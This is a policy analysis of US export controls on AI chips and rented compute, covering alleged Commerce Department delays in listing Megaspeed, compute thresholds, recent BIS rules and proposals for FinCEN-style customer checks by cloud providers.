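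Some former officials described a wider problem of "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick and alleged that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). A later CBS report, quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026), alleges that Lutnick and others interfered so much in 2025 that investigators began sending cases to the FBI. It quotes one former official as saying that "cases died inside Commerce" and alleges that dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips reaching China nearly stopped.

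Caputo and Curi report that in May 2026 a highly classified memo warned President Trump and others about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, whom American intelligence suspected of being a Chinese agent. They rely on six unnamed senior sources who heard the discussions or were briefed on them. They report that Trump approved action against suspected diversion in May, in August and on 5 November. They also report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and others pressed Lutnick and Kessler to act after the memo, but both refused.

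The sources said that on 5 November Bessent confronted Lutnick in the White House Situation Room about the lack of controls, particularly on Megaspeed, and the other officials took Bessent's side. Lutnick seemed to agree, then muttered that he needed to check with the President. They all went to the Oval Office, where Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war with China. Trump called Elon Musk, who supported the controls, and then told the group, "Let's get it done." Outside the room, Lutnick offered to develop some options and come back. When Axios published the story six days later, Commerce had still not acted.

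A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and did not immediately comment on the other allegations. Some of the sources probably belonged to the side that had lost patience with Lutnick, so the reported dialogue deserves some caution. Still, Bessent has since said publicly that Treasury, State and Defense urged Commerce for months to blacklist Megaspeed. When BIS announced the remote-access rule on 15 November, it credited the text and the instruction to Treasury and the National Security Council in the first sentence of its press release. That is a strange way for a bureau to announce its own rule, and it reads as though Commerce had issued the rule under orders and wanted people to know.

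On 23 November BIS announced it was adding seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, including Megaspeed. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. The listing came seventeen months after the inspection and about six months after the first reported approval. A federal indictment alleges that Megaspeed facilitated diversion to China, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

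The harm from the delay is hard to estimate. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list long before the Entity List entry, but the entry goes further because it binds every supplier and carries a presumption that license applications will be denied. Other sellers faced no such bar until November 2026, and no public figure shows how many chips, if any, reached Megaspeed through them.

Stephen Wilcox, a former BIS official, told *Newsweek* that Commerce should have listed Megaspeed when the investigation began. That seems too strict, since it would let BIS cripple a company on an early suspicion. But after June 2025, Commerce could hardly have been waiting to avoid alerting the company, because agents had already interviewed its chief executive. The joint statement does not explain the delay. It cites seventeen defendants charged in six smuggling investigations and an eighteen-fold rise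 in penalties since the Biden administration, which are real results but come from other cases.

### Which safeguards would have worked

Good procedure can do a lot when a department ignores a decision, but very little when the President reverses himself. It is unclear which happened here. One official told Axios that Lutnick had previously met Trump privately to talk him out of the export limit. Lutnick may have undone the approvals of May and August in the same way, or the approvals may have stood and Commerce failed to carry them out.

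Commerce had no formal veto. A committee from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, with Treasury joining where appropriate, decides who goes on the Entity List. Under the EAR, any member can propose a company, a majority can add it, and members normally have to vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal. An agency that loses the vote can appeal, eventually to the President. It is unclear whether any department formally proposed Megaspeed before November. Commerce chairs the committee, circulates the proposals and publishes the results, so a reluctant Secretary has several chances to delay a listing.

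A statutory deadline would therefore need a consequence if it is missed. The 1995 executive order on license reviews already gives agencies 90 days to settle an application or send it to the President, but chip licenses still stalled. A stronger rule would make a listing take effect 15 days after a majority vote or written presidential approval, unless the President cancelled it in writing. If the Axios account is right, this rule could have put Megaspeed on the list by June 2026. Lutnick could still have changed Trump's mind, but Trump would have had to cancel the listing in writing. Mistaken listings would also take effect automatically, so companies would need a quick appeal.

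Recorded votes are a milder remedy. If each department had been required to sign its vote and give reasons, with a classified copy for Congress, the committees could have known during the summer who was resisting. Instead, they learned it from anonymous sources in November. A record doesn't force anyone to act, but an official who expects hostile senators to read the reasons will think harder before writing them.

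This case partly tested reports to Congress as a safeguard. On 23 July Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee announced Elizabeth Warren's statutory demand for information on chip enforcement, but Megaspeed stayed off the list for another four months. Pressure from the majority party had more effect, at least on Lutnick's willingness to testify. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that on 12 November the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, asked Lutnick to appear on 10 December. Lutnick agreed, then backed out, and agreed again after Scott threatened to compel him, according to *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the new arrangement as a sworn, transcribed interview.

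Congress also controls Commerce's funding, but withholding it is a blunt way to apply pressure. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who is in line to chair the panel that funds Commerce, has said he is prepared to withhold funds from the department, as Mollman reports. Unless he exempted BIS, the cut would fall partly on the investigators whose cases stalled.

An inspector general can investigate past conduct but can't put a company on the Entity List. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined whether the bureau checked shipments to China and Hong Kong on time and pursued likely violators. According to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Commerce IG to Investigate Trump Administration Conflicts* (2026), the office has since announced an evaluation of BIS's oversight of advanced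 chips, and Representative Zoe Lofgren wants it to cover Lutnick's conduct as well.

Evaluations like this look backward, but inspectors general can also act faster by reporting a flagrant problem to the head of the department, who must send the report to Congress within seven days. If the frustrated investigators had taken their complaints to the inspector general in 2025, Congress might have heard about the stalled cases a year earlier. But the inspector general would have had to be willing to confront the Secretary. A senior official, Duane Townsend, is currently performing the duties of the post, and a President can remove even a confirmed inspector general.

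Rules on outside interests would probably not have changed the outcome. If Lutnick had stepped aside from Nvidia matters, the decision would probably have gone to Kessler, who was also resisting, according to the Axios account. Cantor Fitzgerald, the financial firm Lutnick led before joining the government, held $310 million of Nvidia stock as of March 2026, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. Newmark, another of his former companies, has facilitated more than $25 billion in AI data center deals, and his son Kyle is a director there. No public evidence shows that these interests affected the Megaspeed case, though Lofgren's letter includes questions about Cantor. The main federal conflict-of-interest law covers the finances of an official's spouse and minor children but not adult children. A stricter rule for the unit could close that gap and make its decisions easier to trust.

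Moving the unit within Commerce would not have helped either, since BIS, NIST and an office under the Secretary all answer to Lutnick. An independent commission could have listed Megaspeed by its own vote in 2025. White House officials seem to have wanted action in 2026, but the White House also loosened the H200 controls in December 2025. BIS's legal powers still make it the most practical home for the unit. If the unit is placed there, a Secretary who overrules it, or holds a case past its deadline, should be required to do so in writing, with a copy to both parties on the committees.

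None of this would have stopped the H200 sales, because the President wanted them. Only a law could do that, by taking the decision away from him. The AI Overwatch Act, now in the House's final defense bill, aims to stop chipmakers from selling China chips in the class of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200's, for at least 18 months. The Business Times reports that Congress was on track to pass it within days, a year after Nvidia, with White House support, lobbied successfully against a similar measure. Under such a law, officials at the unit could not give in to pressure to license banned sales, but they also could not correct the limit if Congress had set it in the wrong place.

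## Writing the rules and keeping them current

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had to redraw its limits on AI chips several times. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of chips that were fast both at calculation and at exchanging data with neighboring chips. Nvidia slowed the connections, kept most of the calculating speed, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. BIS dropped the connection test a year after imposing it, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was slow at calculation but had very fast memory, which suits running a finished model. The government did not restrict it until April 2025.

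The unit would have the same trouble with rented compute, and customers could adapt faster, since changing a cloud order is much easier than redesigning a chip.

### From a risk to a number

Rule writers have to start with a harm specific enough that an engineer can estimate the compute it requires. One such harm is "A Chinese military supplier rents enough chips to train a model that finds flaws in American software." "China could misuse AI" is too vague to set a limit from. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed harms as different as weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. A propaganda campaign needs far fewer chips than a frontier training run, so no single limit can suit the whole list.

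The choice of metric depends partly on who can observe it. An exporter can work out a chip's TPP from the data sheet before shipping it. A data center knows how many chips it has assigned to each customer. Total FLOP is a better guide to how powerful a trained model will be, but nobody knows the total until the run ends, so a provider has to forecast it from the size and length of the order.

Under the January 2026 chip rule, an individual chip qualifies for case-by-case review for export to China if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026). Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. AMD's MI325X is much closer to the limits, at roughly 20,900 and 6,000. BIS seems to have picked the products it was willing to license and set the limits just above them.

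The rule also caps volume, because a limit on each chip does not restrict how many a buyer can have. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An American laboratory not controlled by any Chinese-headquartered company must also test the chips, or a sample from each batch.

The cap is generous. If Nvidia had shipped 200,000 H200s to American customers, it could seek licenses for 100,000 more for China. Running together at 40% of peak speed, those 100,000 chips would perform $10^{26}$ operations in about a month. Their combined TPP would be more than 130 times the level at which the November rule requires a license for a data center in Malaysia. The rules don't formally conflict, since BIS reviews both kinds of application case by case, but the cap and the licensing threshold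 seem to reflect different views of the risk.

### What each threshold catches

The November limit is a measure of speed, equal to about 758 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. The 2023 AI order's reporting line of $10^{26}$ FLOP was a measure of total work. Even at 40% of peak speed, a better rate than the 34% that Heim and colleagues assumed, those chips would take more than ten years to reach the line:

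$$758 \times 9.9 \times 10^{14} \times 0.40 \approx 3.0 \times 10^{17} \text{ operations per second}$$

$$\frac{10^{26}}{3.0 \times 10^{17}} \approx 3.3 \times 10^{8} \text{ seconds} \approx 10.6 \text{ years}$$

At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, renting 758 H100s for a year costs about $13 million, and a run of $10^{26}$ operations on H100s costs about $140 million.

| Threshold | What it measures | In H100s | Catches | Misses |
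|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s (January 2026) | One chip | One chip a third faster | The newest chips going to China | Large clusters of permitted chips, up to the volume cap |
| 12,000,000 TPP (November 2026) | Speed of the chips serving certain foreign-headquartered customers | 758 | Medium-sized clusters, for training or running models | Orders split between unconnected data centers; all other customers |
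| $10^{26}$ FLOP (2023 order) | Total work in one training run | About 32,500 for 90 days | The largest training runs | Efficient or specialized models, and all use after training |

DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, chips Nvidia had designed to stay under the 2022 limits. Together they have about 32 million TPP, nearly three times the November limit. If DeepSeek had rented them in Malaysia under the present rule, the supplier would have needed a license. But the model's published size and training data imply about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a thirtieth of the 2023 threshold of $10^{26}$, so a provider checking only for that threshold would have had nothing to report.

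The lower limit wouldn't have stopped a customer willing to wait either. V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, which 758 H100s could supply in five months. A Chinese-headquartered company can therefore still train a model of that class without exceeding the November limit.

The two limits differ most when applied to running models, known as inference. V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters to process each token (a word or fragment of a word), which takes roughly 74 billion operations. At a tenth of peak speed, a realistic figure for inference, 758 H100s would produce about a million tokens a second, enough to run some 20,000 AI agents at once, each writing 50 tokens a second. The November rule can cover a cluster of this size, but a limit on training FLOP never would, however many agents the customer ran.

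Inference is also easier to split up than training. A company could rent 700 chips from each of two unrelated data centers and stay under the limit in both. Training across two sites is awkward because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but separate copies of a finished model can run almost anywhere. The rule adds up the chips in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to work as a unified whole. Two competitors' data centers probably don't qualify just because they share a tenant.

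### Consulting, publishing and taking comments

Before BIS publishes a rule, other departments and the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs review the draft. The unit should also show the technical parts to engineers from cloud companies. BIS already has industry advisory committees that can meet in closed session. These engineers know especially well how a customer might split an order or disguise a training run, but their employers profit from high limits, so the unit would do better to ask them for measurements than for opinions on what the limits should be.

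Under the ordinary procedure, an agency then publishes a proposal, takes comments for perhaps 60 days, answers them and issues a final rule. Even a well-run agency often needs a year. The customer-identification rule for cloud companies, ordered in January 2021, still seems unfinished.

An interim final rule is much faster. BIS filed the November rule on a Monday, and it was in force that Thursday. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, this form lets Commerce bypass much of the normal process, and agencies often reserve it for emergencies. BIS uses it routinely for AI chips. It did so for the October 2023 revision, both of its big AI chip rules of January 2025 and the September 2025 rule on affiliates.

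The main argument for the shortcut is surprise. Buyers who see a proposal can stock up before it takes effect, and a stockpile of chips lasts for years. But the shortcut skips only the public stage. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) describes an interim final rule that reached White House reviewers in June 2026, although the government had listed it in its Spring 2025 agenda of planned rules. There was also little surprise left in November, because Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had given Chinese customers three months' warning when it reported in August that industry might see a draft as soon as September.

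The text of the November control leaves unclear whether different companies' chips are counted together. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the control as covering a significant volume of compute for "an entity" headquartered in one of the listed countries, while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". Suppose two unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 400 H100s in the same building. Each is well under the limit if counted separately, but together they exceed it. A cloud company's lawyer would have raised this soon after seeing a proposal. Instead, Morrison Foerster advised companies to consider commenting on how BIS adds up the chips.

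Comments are due by 19 January 2027. Data centers that already serve such customers need a license by 17 February, so BIS will have 29 days to read the comments and correct anything that affects those data centers. In practice, operators will have to apply before BIS responds to any comments.

The legal risk of skipping public comment depends on the law behind the rule. ECRA lets BIS skip comments and exempts export rules from most of the usual grounds for challenging an agency in court. A company can still argue that BIS exceeded the act or violated the Constitution, but not just that it skipped a procedural step. Rules under the emergency-powers law, which would support the customer checks, have no blanket exemption. If the unit skipped comments on those rules and was sued, it would have to convince the court that it had good cause or that the rule concerned foreign affairs. If it failed,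 the court could strike the rule down and the unit would have to start again. The unit therefore shouldn't follow BIS's practice on export rules when it writes rules for customer checks.

Even for export rules, a fair test for skipping advance notice is whether notice would let customers escape the control. New limits on chip sales usually meet this test because customers could stockpile chips before the limits took effect, but record-keeping duties don't because customers can't avoid them by acting early. When the unit does issue an interim rule without advance notice, it should commit to answering the comments by a fixed date, since the rule can otherwise stay in force indefinitely without a reply.

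### The November 2026 rule

The central control, in a new section 744.24 of the export regulations, requires a license for data centers that serve Chinese-headquartered and similar customers above the 12,000,000 TPP limit. It applies only if the supplier knows how the chips will be used. But the regulations count awareness that a use is highly probable as knowledge, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

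Morrison Foerster describes two features that make the control harder to avoid. It applies to later changes of use, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale, and to American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value. The exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos or products for users, makes the control easier to avoid. BIS reasons that these systems pose less of a threat, but the same chips can train a language model, and a data center would need technical evidence as well as the customer's word to know how the chips were being used.

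A separate control requires licenses, regardless of the final user, for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. The 12,000,000 TPP limit applies only to the data center control, so a Malaysian university buying eight H100s would now appear to need a license. The Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, which makes this list much quicker to update than the compute limit.

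Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including on indirect ownership or control. The warning signs BIS had already published include a data center that can't show it has enough power and cooling for the chips it ordered, and a cloud company that can't affirm that its users are not headquartered in China (Bureau of Industry and Security). *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025) requires chip factories to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data center chip unless they can show otherwise. The new rule gives them fewer ways to show it.

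The 90-day period protects only data centers that were already serving these customers on a significant scale. Some shipments already in transit get 30 days, subject to conditions. Other companies had to comply at once, relying on a 132-page rule and an official FAQ. The Bureau of Industry and Security posts instructions for the American exemption on its website, with a note that they "may change" and a request to check for updates. An exporter could lose an exemption by following outdated instructions, so the unit should at least date every version and keep the old ones public.

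### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's framework of January 2025 was far more complex. It sorted countries into three tiers. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) summarizes these as exemption from licensing for close allies, presumed approval for most other countries and presumed denial for countries such as China. A country in the middle tier lost presumed approval once it had received its allocation of chips.

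The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) described a single authorization that would have let large cloud companies build around the world. An American company would have had to keep at least 50% of its controlled chips in the United States and at least 75% in the United States and allied countries together, with no more than 7% in any other single country. The rule also offered an exception for small orders, which required advance notice to the Bureau for shipments of 3,200,000 total processing performance (TPP) or more (about 200 H100s), according to a summary on JD Supra.

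One part of the framework was designed to stay current without new rules. The new control on model weights started at $10^{26}$ operations, but it exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. Officials would have needed a reliable way to compare models, but the idea was sound, because there is little point in controlling the export of a model when a better one is free online.

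Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and to comment on it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS gave up enforcement two days before the deadline.

Leaving the diffusion rule's text in the regulations until November 2026 did damage because of how the rule was drafted. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a license to sell advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the diffusion rule moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, out of its original section. When BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, it was unclear whether the older requirement still applied.

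A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, that the license was required. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, the administration had "left the door open" in the intervening year, and it is unclear how many chips went through. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) notes that genuine data center operators could continue to use and service their chips until further notice.

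BIS could have fixed this in the summer of 2025 by tracing each provision that the diffusion rule had moved and publishing a short document to put the old ones back. Two lawyers could perhaps have done that in a few weeks. Deleting the rule without replacement text wouldn't have worked, because it might have removed the older requirement for good. BIS planned to formally rescind the rule by the end of September 2026 but missed that date. Miller & Chevalier mentions heavy staff turnover and a long government shutdown in this period, which may explain part of the delay.

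Morrison Foerster points out that the November rule kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made chips. An exporter who reads only that BIS "rescinded" the diffusion rule will not know that these parts remain.

### The affiliates rule

BIS also shelved the affiliates rule, this time for diplomatic reasons. The rule covers any firm in which listed companies own at least half. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* explains that the shares of several listed owners count together, and that control without ownership isn't enough. For example, a Singapore cloud firm is covered if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 25%. The firm isn't covered if its only listed owner holds 49% and has seats on the board, although BIS treats the connection as a warning sign.

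A fixed percentage is easy to apply once a company knows the owners, but finding them is the main expense. Owners can also easily avoid the threshold by selling a few shares. Thea Kendler, who ran export licensing at Commerce under Biden, said in Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* that the rule's success would depend on whether small and medium-sized firms could manage the extra checks and how well the government enforced it.

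The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended its rule expanding end-user controls for affiliates during trade talks with China. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026. In mid-2026 Miller & Chevalier advised companies to use the pause to prepare, since the rule would return automatically. BIS then extended the suspension by two months. Companies that prepared have so far had no use for that work, and they may be slower to prepare next time.

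The rule also used a different test from the November one, which depends on where a customer's headquarters and ultimate parent are located. The Singapore firm with two listed owners might be restricted under the rule's test but not under the November test. The unit should settle on one definition of ownership for customer checks, or at least publish a table showing how the tests differ.

### A review cycle

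When BIS revised the chip controls in 2023, press reports predicted updates at least once a year, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Press predictions don't oblige anyone to make updates, so the unit's mandate could require a full review of every threshold each year, plus a quicker one within 60 days whenever an agreed figure moves too far. The triggers below are suggestions.

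| What changes | Figure to watch | Who supplies it | Trigger for an early review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | TPP, memory bandwidth and sales of each new chip | Chipmakers, with BIS engineers checking | A widely sold chip halves the number that fit under a limit |
| Training efficiency | Compute needed to reach a fixed score on dangerous tasks | CAISSI, from its own tests, developers' figures and outside estimates | The compute needed falls by half |
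| Growth of inference | Share of large customers' chip-hours that goes to running models | Compute providers, as totals without customer names | The share rises by ten percentage points in a year |
| Evasion | Customers just under a limit, and confirmed diversion | Compute providers and BIS investigators | Orders bunch at 80–100% of the limit, or agents confirm a new method |

The first trigger would have been met before BIS issued the November rule. Each chip in Nvidia's GB200 systems has a TPP of about 40,000, so 300 of them reach the same threshold as 758 H100s. That much compute costs less with each generation, so more ordinary businesses will cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

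Gains in training efficiency are a reason to lower the threshold. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability halves every year. A model that took $10^{26}$ operations in 2023 would take $1.25 \times 10^{25}$ in 2026, and a cluster at the November limit would need about 16 months to train it instead of more than ten years. An automatic formula tied to chip speed would therefore move the threshold in the wrong direction for security. The unit has to decide how many harmless customers it is willing to check to catch a dangerous one, and it should state that decision in its published reasons.

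Some of these figures will be poor at first. Developers give CAISSI information voluntarily and may keep training compute secret. Providers will have to estimate the split between training and inference from technical traces. The evasion figure is probably the easiest to collect and the most useful. If 30 customers in Malaysia each rent between 650 and 750 H100s and almost none rent 800, the unit will have evidence of evasion that it would not have got from consultation.

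If the unit misses a review, the old threshold should stay in force. An automatic expiry would put more pressure on officials, but it would also let anyone who disliked a control get rid of it by delaying the review. The Secretary could instead be required to publish an explanation within 30 days.

Frequent rule changes are expensive for companies. In June 2026 BIS fined the German manufacturer Bosch about $36 million over sales to Huawei that needed licenses under a 2020 rule. BIS found that Bosch's small American compliance team had lacked the expertise and resources to handle the new rule, according to Miller & Chevalier. The unit could limit the burden by putting routine changes into effect on one fixed date each year, with at least 60 days' notice, and reserving immediate changes for cases of evasion.

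## Running customer checks, reports and licenses

Once the rules are in force, most of the unit's daily work would be individual cases. Suppose a robotics company registered in Singapore wants to rent 20,000 H100 chips from an American provider in Virginia for 120 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the order is worth about $115 million. At 40% of peak speed, the chips would perform about $8.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, or 82% of a $10^{26}$ threshold. The company needs no export license because the chips stay in Virginia. Any duty to check the company would have to come from the unfinished identity rule under the 2021 cloud order.

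### From order to decision

Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the provider keeps a running total of each customer's compute, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reaches the threshold without passing the checks loses access. The robotics company would set off the first warning on day 73 and the second on day 117. If it extended its contract, it would cross the threshold on day 146, so the provider would have 29 days after the second warning to finish the checks, which is probably enough. A customer with 200,000 chips would go from 80% to 100% in three days, which is too short. The provider therefore has to do the checks for very large orders before it signs, and the warnings are mainly useful for customers that grow.

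The running total also includes failed experiments and test runs. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times the compute of the training run alone. A customer that reaches $10^{26}$ may therefore have used only a quarter to a half of that on its final training run, so a threshold on rented compute is stricter than the same number applied to one run.

The provider first identifies the company by collecting its proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, tax number, governing documents and the names of its directors and senior managers. For key staff and every beneficial owner, it also records aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identity number. Under the FinCEN definition that the two researchers borrowed, a beneficial owner is a person who has substantial control of the company or holds at least 25% of it.

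That definition suits money laundering, where investigators want to find the person behind the money, better than it suits compute. If a Chinese state fund owns 40% of the robotics company, no individual owns that stake, and the form may show only the Singaporean chief executive. The provider should therefore record corporate and government owners too, much as the Bureau of Industry and Security now expects of overseas data centers. Verifying ownership will be harder than recording it. Singapore keeps a central register of who controls its companies but doesn't open it to the public, so the provider would have to rely partly on the customer's own documents.

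Next the provider compares the company with the government's high-risk profile. The suggested factors vary in strength. A match with the Entity List or the Treasury's sanctions list is decisive. Unclear funding, or a request for far more compute than the leading models need, is at least worth asking about. Other factors are weaker. They include internet addresses in a country of concern, which a customer can hide with cheap software, and managers who hold posts at research institutions there, as many respectable scientists do. If every weak sign led to a report, most reports would only identify AI companies that employ Chinese academics. The unit would do better to require a report only when a company matches a list or shows two or more weaker signs.

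The robotics company's largest shareholder is the state fund, and one of its directors works at a university in Beijing, so the provider reports the company. The unit can compare the names with license files, earlier reports and whatever intelligence other agencies will share. It can then clear the customer, ask for more documents, set conditions such as a ban on subletting the chips, or order the provider to stop. The provider may serve the customer until the unit objects. A report filed at signing therefore gives the unit several weeks, while one filed at the 80% warning arrives when the customer already has a saved copy of a nearly finished model.

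After clearance, the provider keeps watching for changes such as a bigger contract, a subtenant, or use that doesn't fit the stated purpose. If a customer said it would run an existing model but its chips exchange data in the pattern of a training run, the provider should ask why. Heim and colleagues cautioned that a provider can't currently verify what data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Customer checks can therefore support a rule about who may train a large model, but they help little with a rule about how to train it safely.

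### Splitting an order

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers began to spread their deposits over several days or several banks to stay under the threshold. Congress made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

A compute customer can do the same. Suppose the robotics company really needs $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations. If it divides the work equally among three providers, each records 40% of the threshold, which is too little to trigger even the first warning.

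The company can train for a while at the first data center, save the unfinished model and continue at the second, so it doesn't have to connect the three data centers. The saved files for a very large model might come to 10 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can move in a little over two hours. Developers' preference for one large cluster over scattered chips, which somewhat reassured Egan and Heim, doesn't stop a customer from using several large clusters in turn. The main obstacle is finding three suppliers that each have thousands of chips free at the right time.

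A lower reporting line would make splitting harder. If every provider reports customers above a fraction $r$ of the threshold $T$, a customer that needs $C$ operations can avoid all reports only by using at least this many providers:

$$n = \frac{C}{rT}$$

The company needs three providers if reports start at 50% of the threshold, and 12 if they start at 10%. Few companies could find 12 providers with enough spare chips. The 10% line would create more paperwork, because it would apply to any customer spending about $14 million or more. But these reports could be very short, with just an identifier and a running total, and the full checks could still start near the threshold.

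A buyer can also open several accounts with the same provider. The original proposal left detecting this to providers' own fraud teams, which probably already look for it when they enforce their terms of service. Shared payment details or staff would often reveal that the accounts belong to the same buyer. Shell companies are harder to detect, so the researchers suggested that government investigators do their own spot checks, which is realistic because there are so few large customers.

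### Sharing records without exposing customers

Catching a customer who splits an order among providers requires combining the providers' records. If the providers do this among themselves, they run into antitrust law. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete for the same customers, and a shared list of who is buying how many chips could help them fix prices or divide the market. Egan and Heim wanted Commerce to publish guidance with the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, and thought Congress might have to give providers statutory protection. They took some hope from those two agencies' statement that companies could share information about cyber threats through a well-designed scheme without raising antitrust concerns. The comparison is limited because a compute report describes a paying customer, whereas a cyber-threat report usually describes an attacker's tools.

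Cryptography could limit what each provider learns about the others' customers. In private set intersection, two companies compare scrambled versions of their customer lists and learn only which entries appear on both. The method finds only exact matches, so a buyer using three shell companies would go undetected unless the providers also compared owners' identity numbers or bank accounts.

A simpler approach would be for each provider to report to the unit, which would add up the totals and contact the providers only when a combined total crossed the threshold. Providers would then learn almost nothing about one another's sales. The drawback is that the government would hold a database of who is training what, which foreign spies and commercial rivals would want to see. ECRA protects license files from public release, but reports under the 2021 cloud order might have to rely on the general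 exemption for confidential business information, so the unit should ask Congress for stronger protection.

Some providers sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware hides a customer's data even from the provider, but they still count chip-hours for billing, so the threshold still works. Customers' stated purposes are more sensitive, because Google and Microsoft develop AI models as well as renting out chips, and a start-up won't want to describe its next model to a competitor. Providers should keep those descriptions away from their own model teams. The unit should also set a date for deleting directors' home addresses and identity numbers.

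### FinCEN as a model

US law already allows both kinds of sharing in banking. Under the PATRIOT Act of 2001, FinCEN can send banks the names of suspects, and the banks must search their accounts for matches. The act also protects banks from liability when they notify FinCEN and then tell one another about suspected money laundering. The unit would want both powers and would probably need a new law to get them.

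FinCEN receives two main kinds of report. Banks file a currency report automatically when a cash transaction passes $10,000. They file a suspicious activity report when they suspect a crime, generally within 30 days, and must not tell the customer. FinCEN keeps the reports in a database that police and prosecutors can search, analyzes some of them for trends, and exchanges intelligence through the Egmont Group, a network of 166 national financial intelligence units in 2023. Compute providers could file the same two kinds of report, one automatically for large compute totals and the other for high-risk customers.

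President Biden's 2024 budget proposed $229 million for FinCEN, with funding for 350 staff. The financial industry spent far more. Egan and Heim cited an estimate that American institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022, and institutions worldwide $274.1 billion. The estimate came from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance tools and so has some interest in a high figure, but even a quarter of the American figure would be more than 40 times FinCEN's budget.

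Most of that expense comes from the volume of reports, and the compute scheme would produce very few. In fiscal 2023 FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports and 20.8 million currency reports, more than 70,000 for each of its 350 employees, so its staff can read only a small fraction. The unit might receive a few hundred reports a year and could read them all. Even a $100,000 investigation would add less than 0.1% to the robotics company's bill.

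The banking model fits less well in other respects. A suspicious activity report flags a possible crime, and a prosecutor can use it years later. Training a large model is usually legal, and the unit would have to decide within days whether to interrupt it. Banks also have long experience of recognizing money laundering, although many ignored the duty to report it until regulators began to fine them. Nobody has comparable experience with dangerous compute customers. Banks in most countries follow common standards from the intergovernmental Financial Action Task Force, while a compute customer may be able to avoid American checks by using a foreign supplier that has none.

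FinCEN has also narrowed a reporting rule that the 2023 proposal partly relied on. From January 2024, most companies registered in the United States were supposed to tell FinCEN who owned them, and Egan and Heim hoped this would make shell companies less useful for hiding compute purchases. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted all companies created in the United States, so only foreign companies that register to do business there must still report. A Delaware shell company can therefore rent chips without telling FinCEN who owns it.

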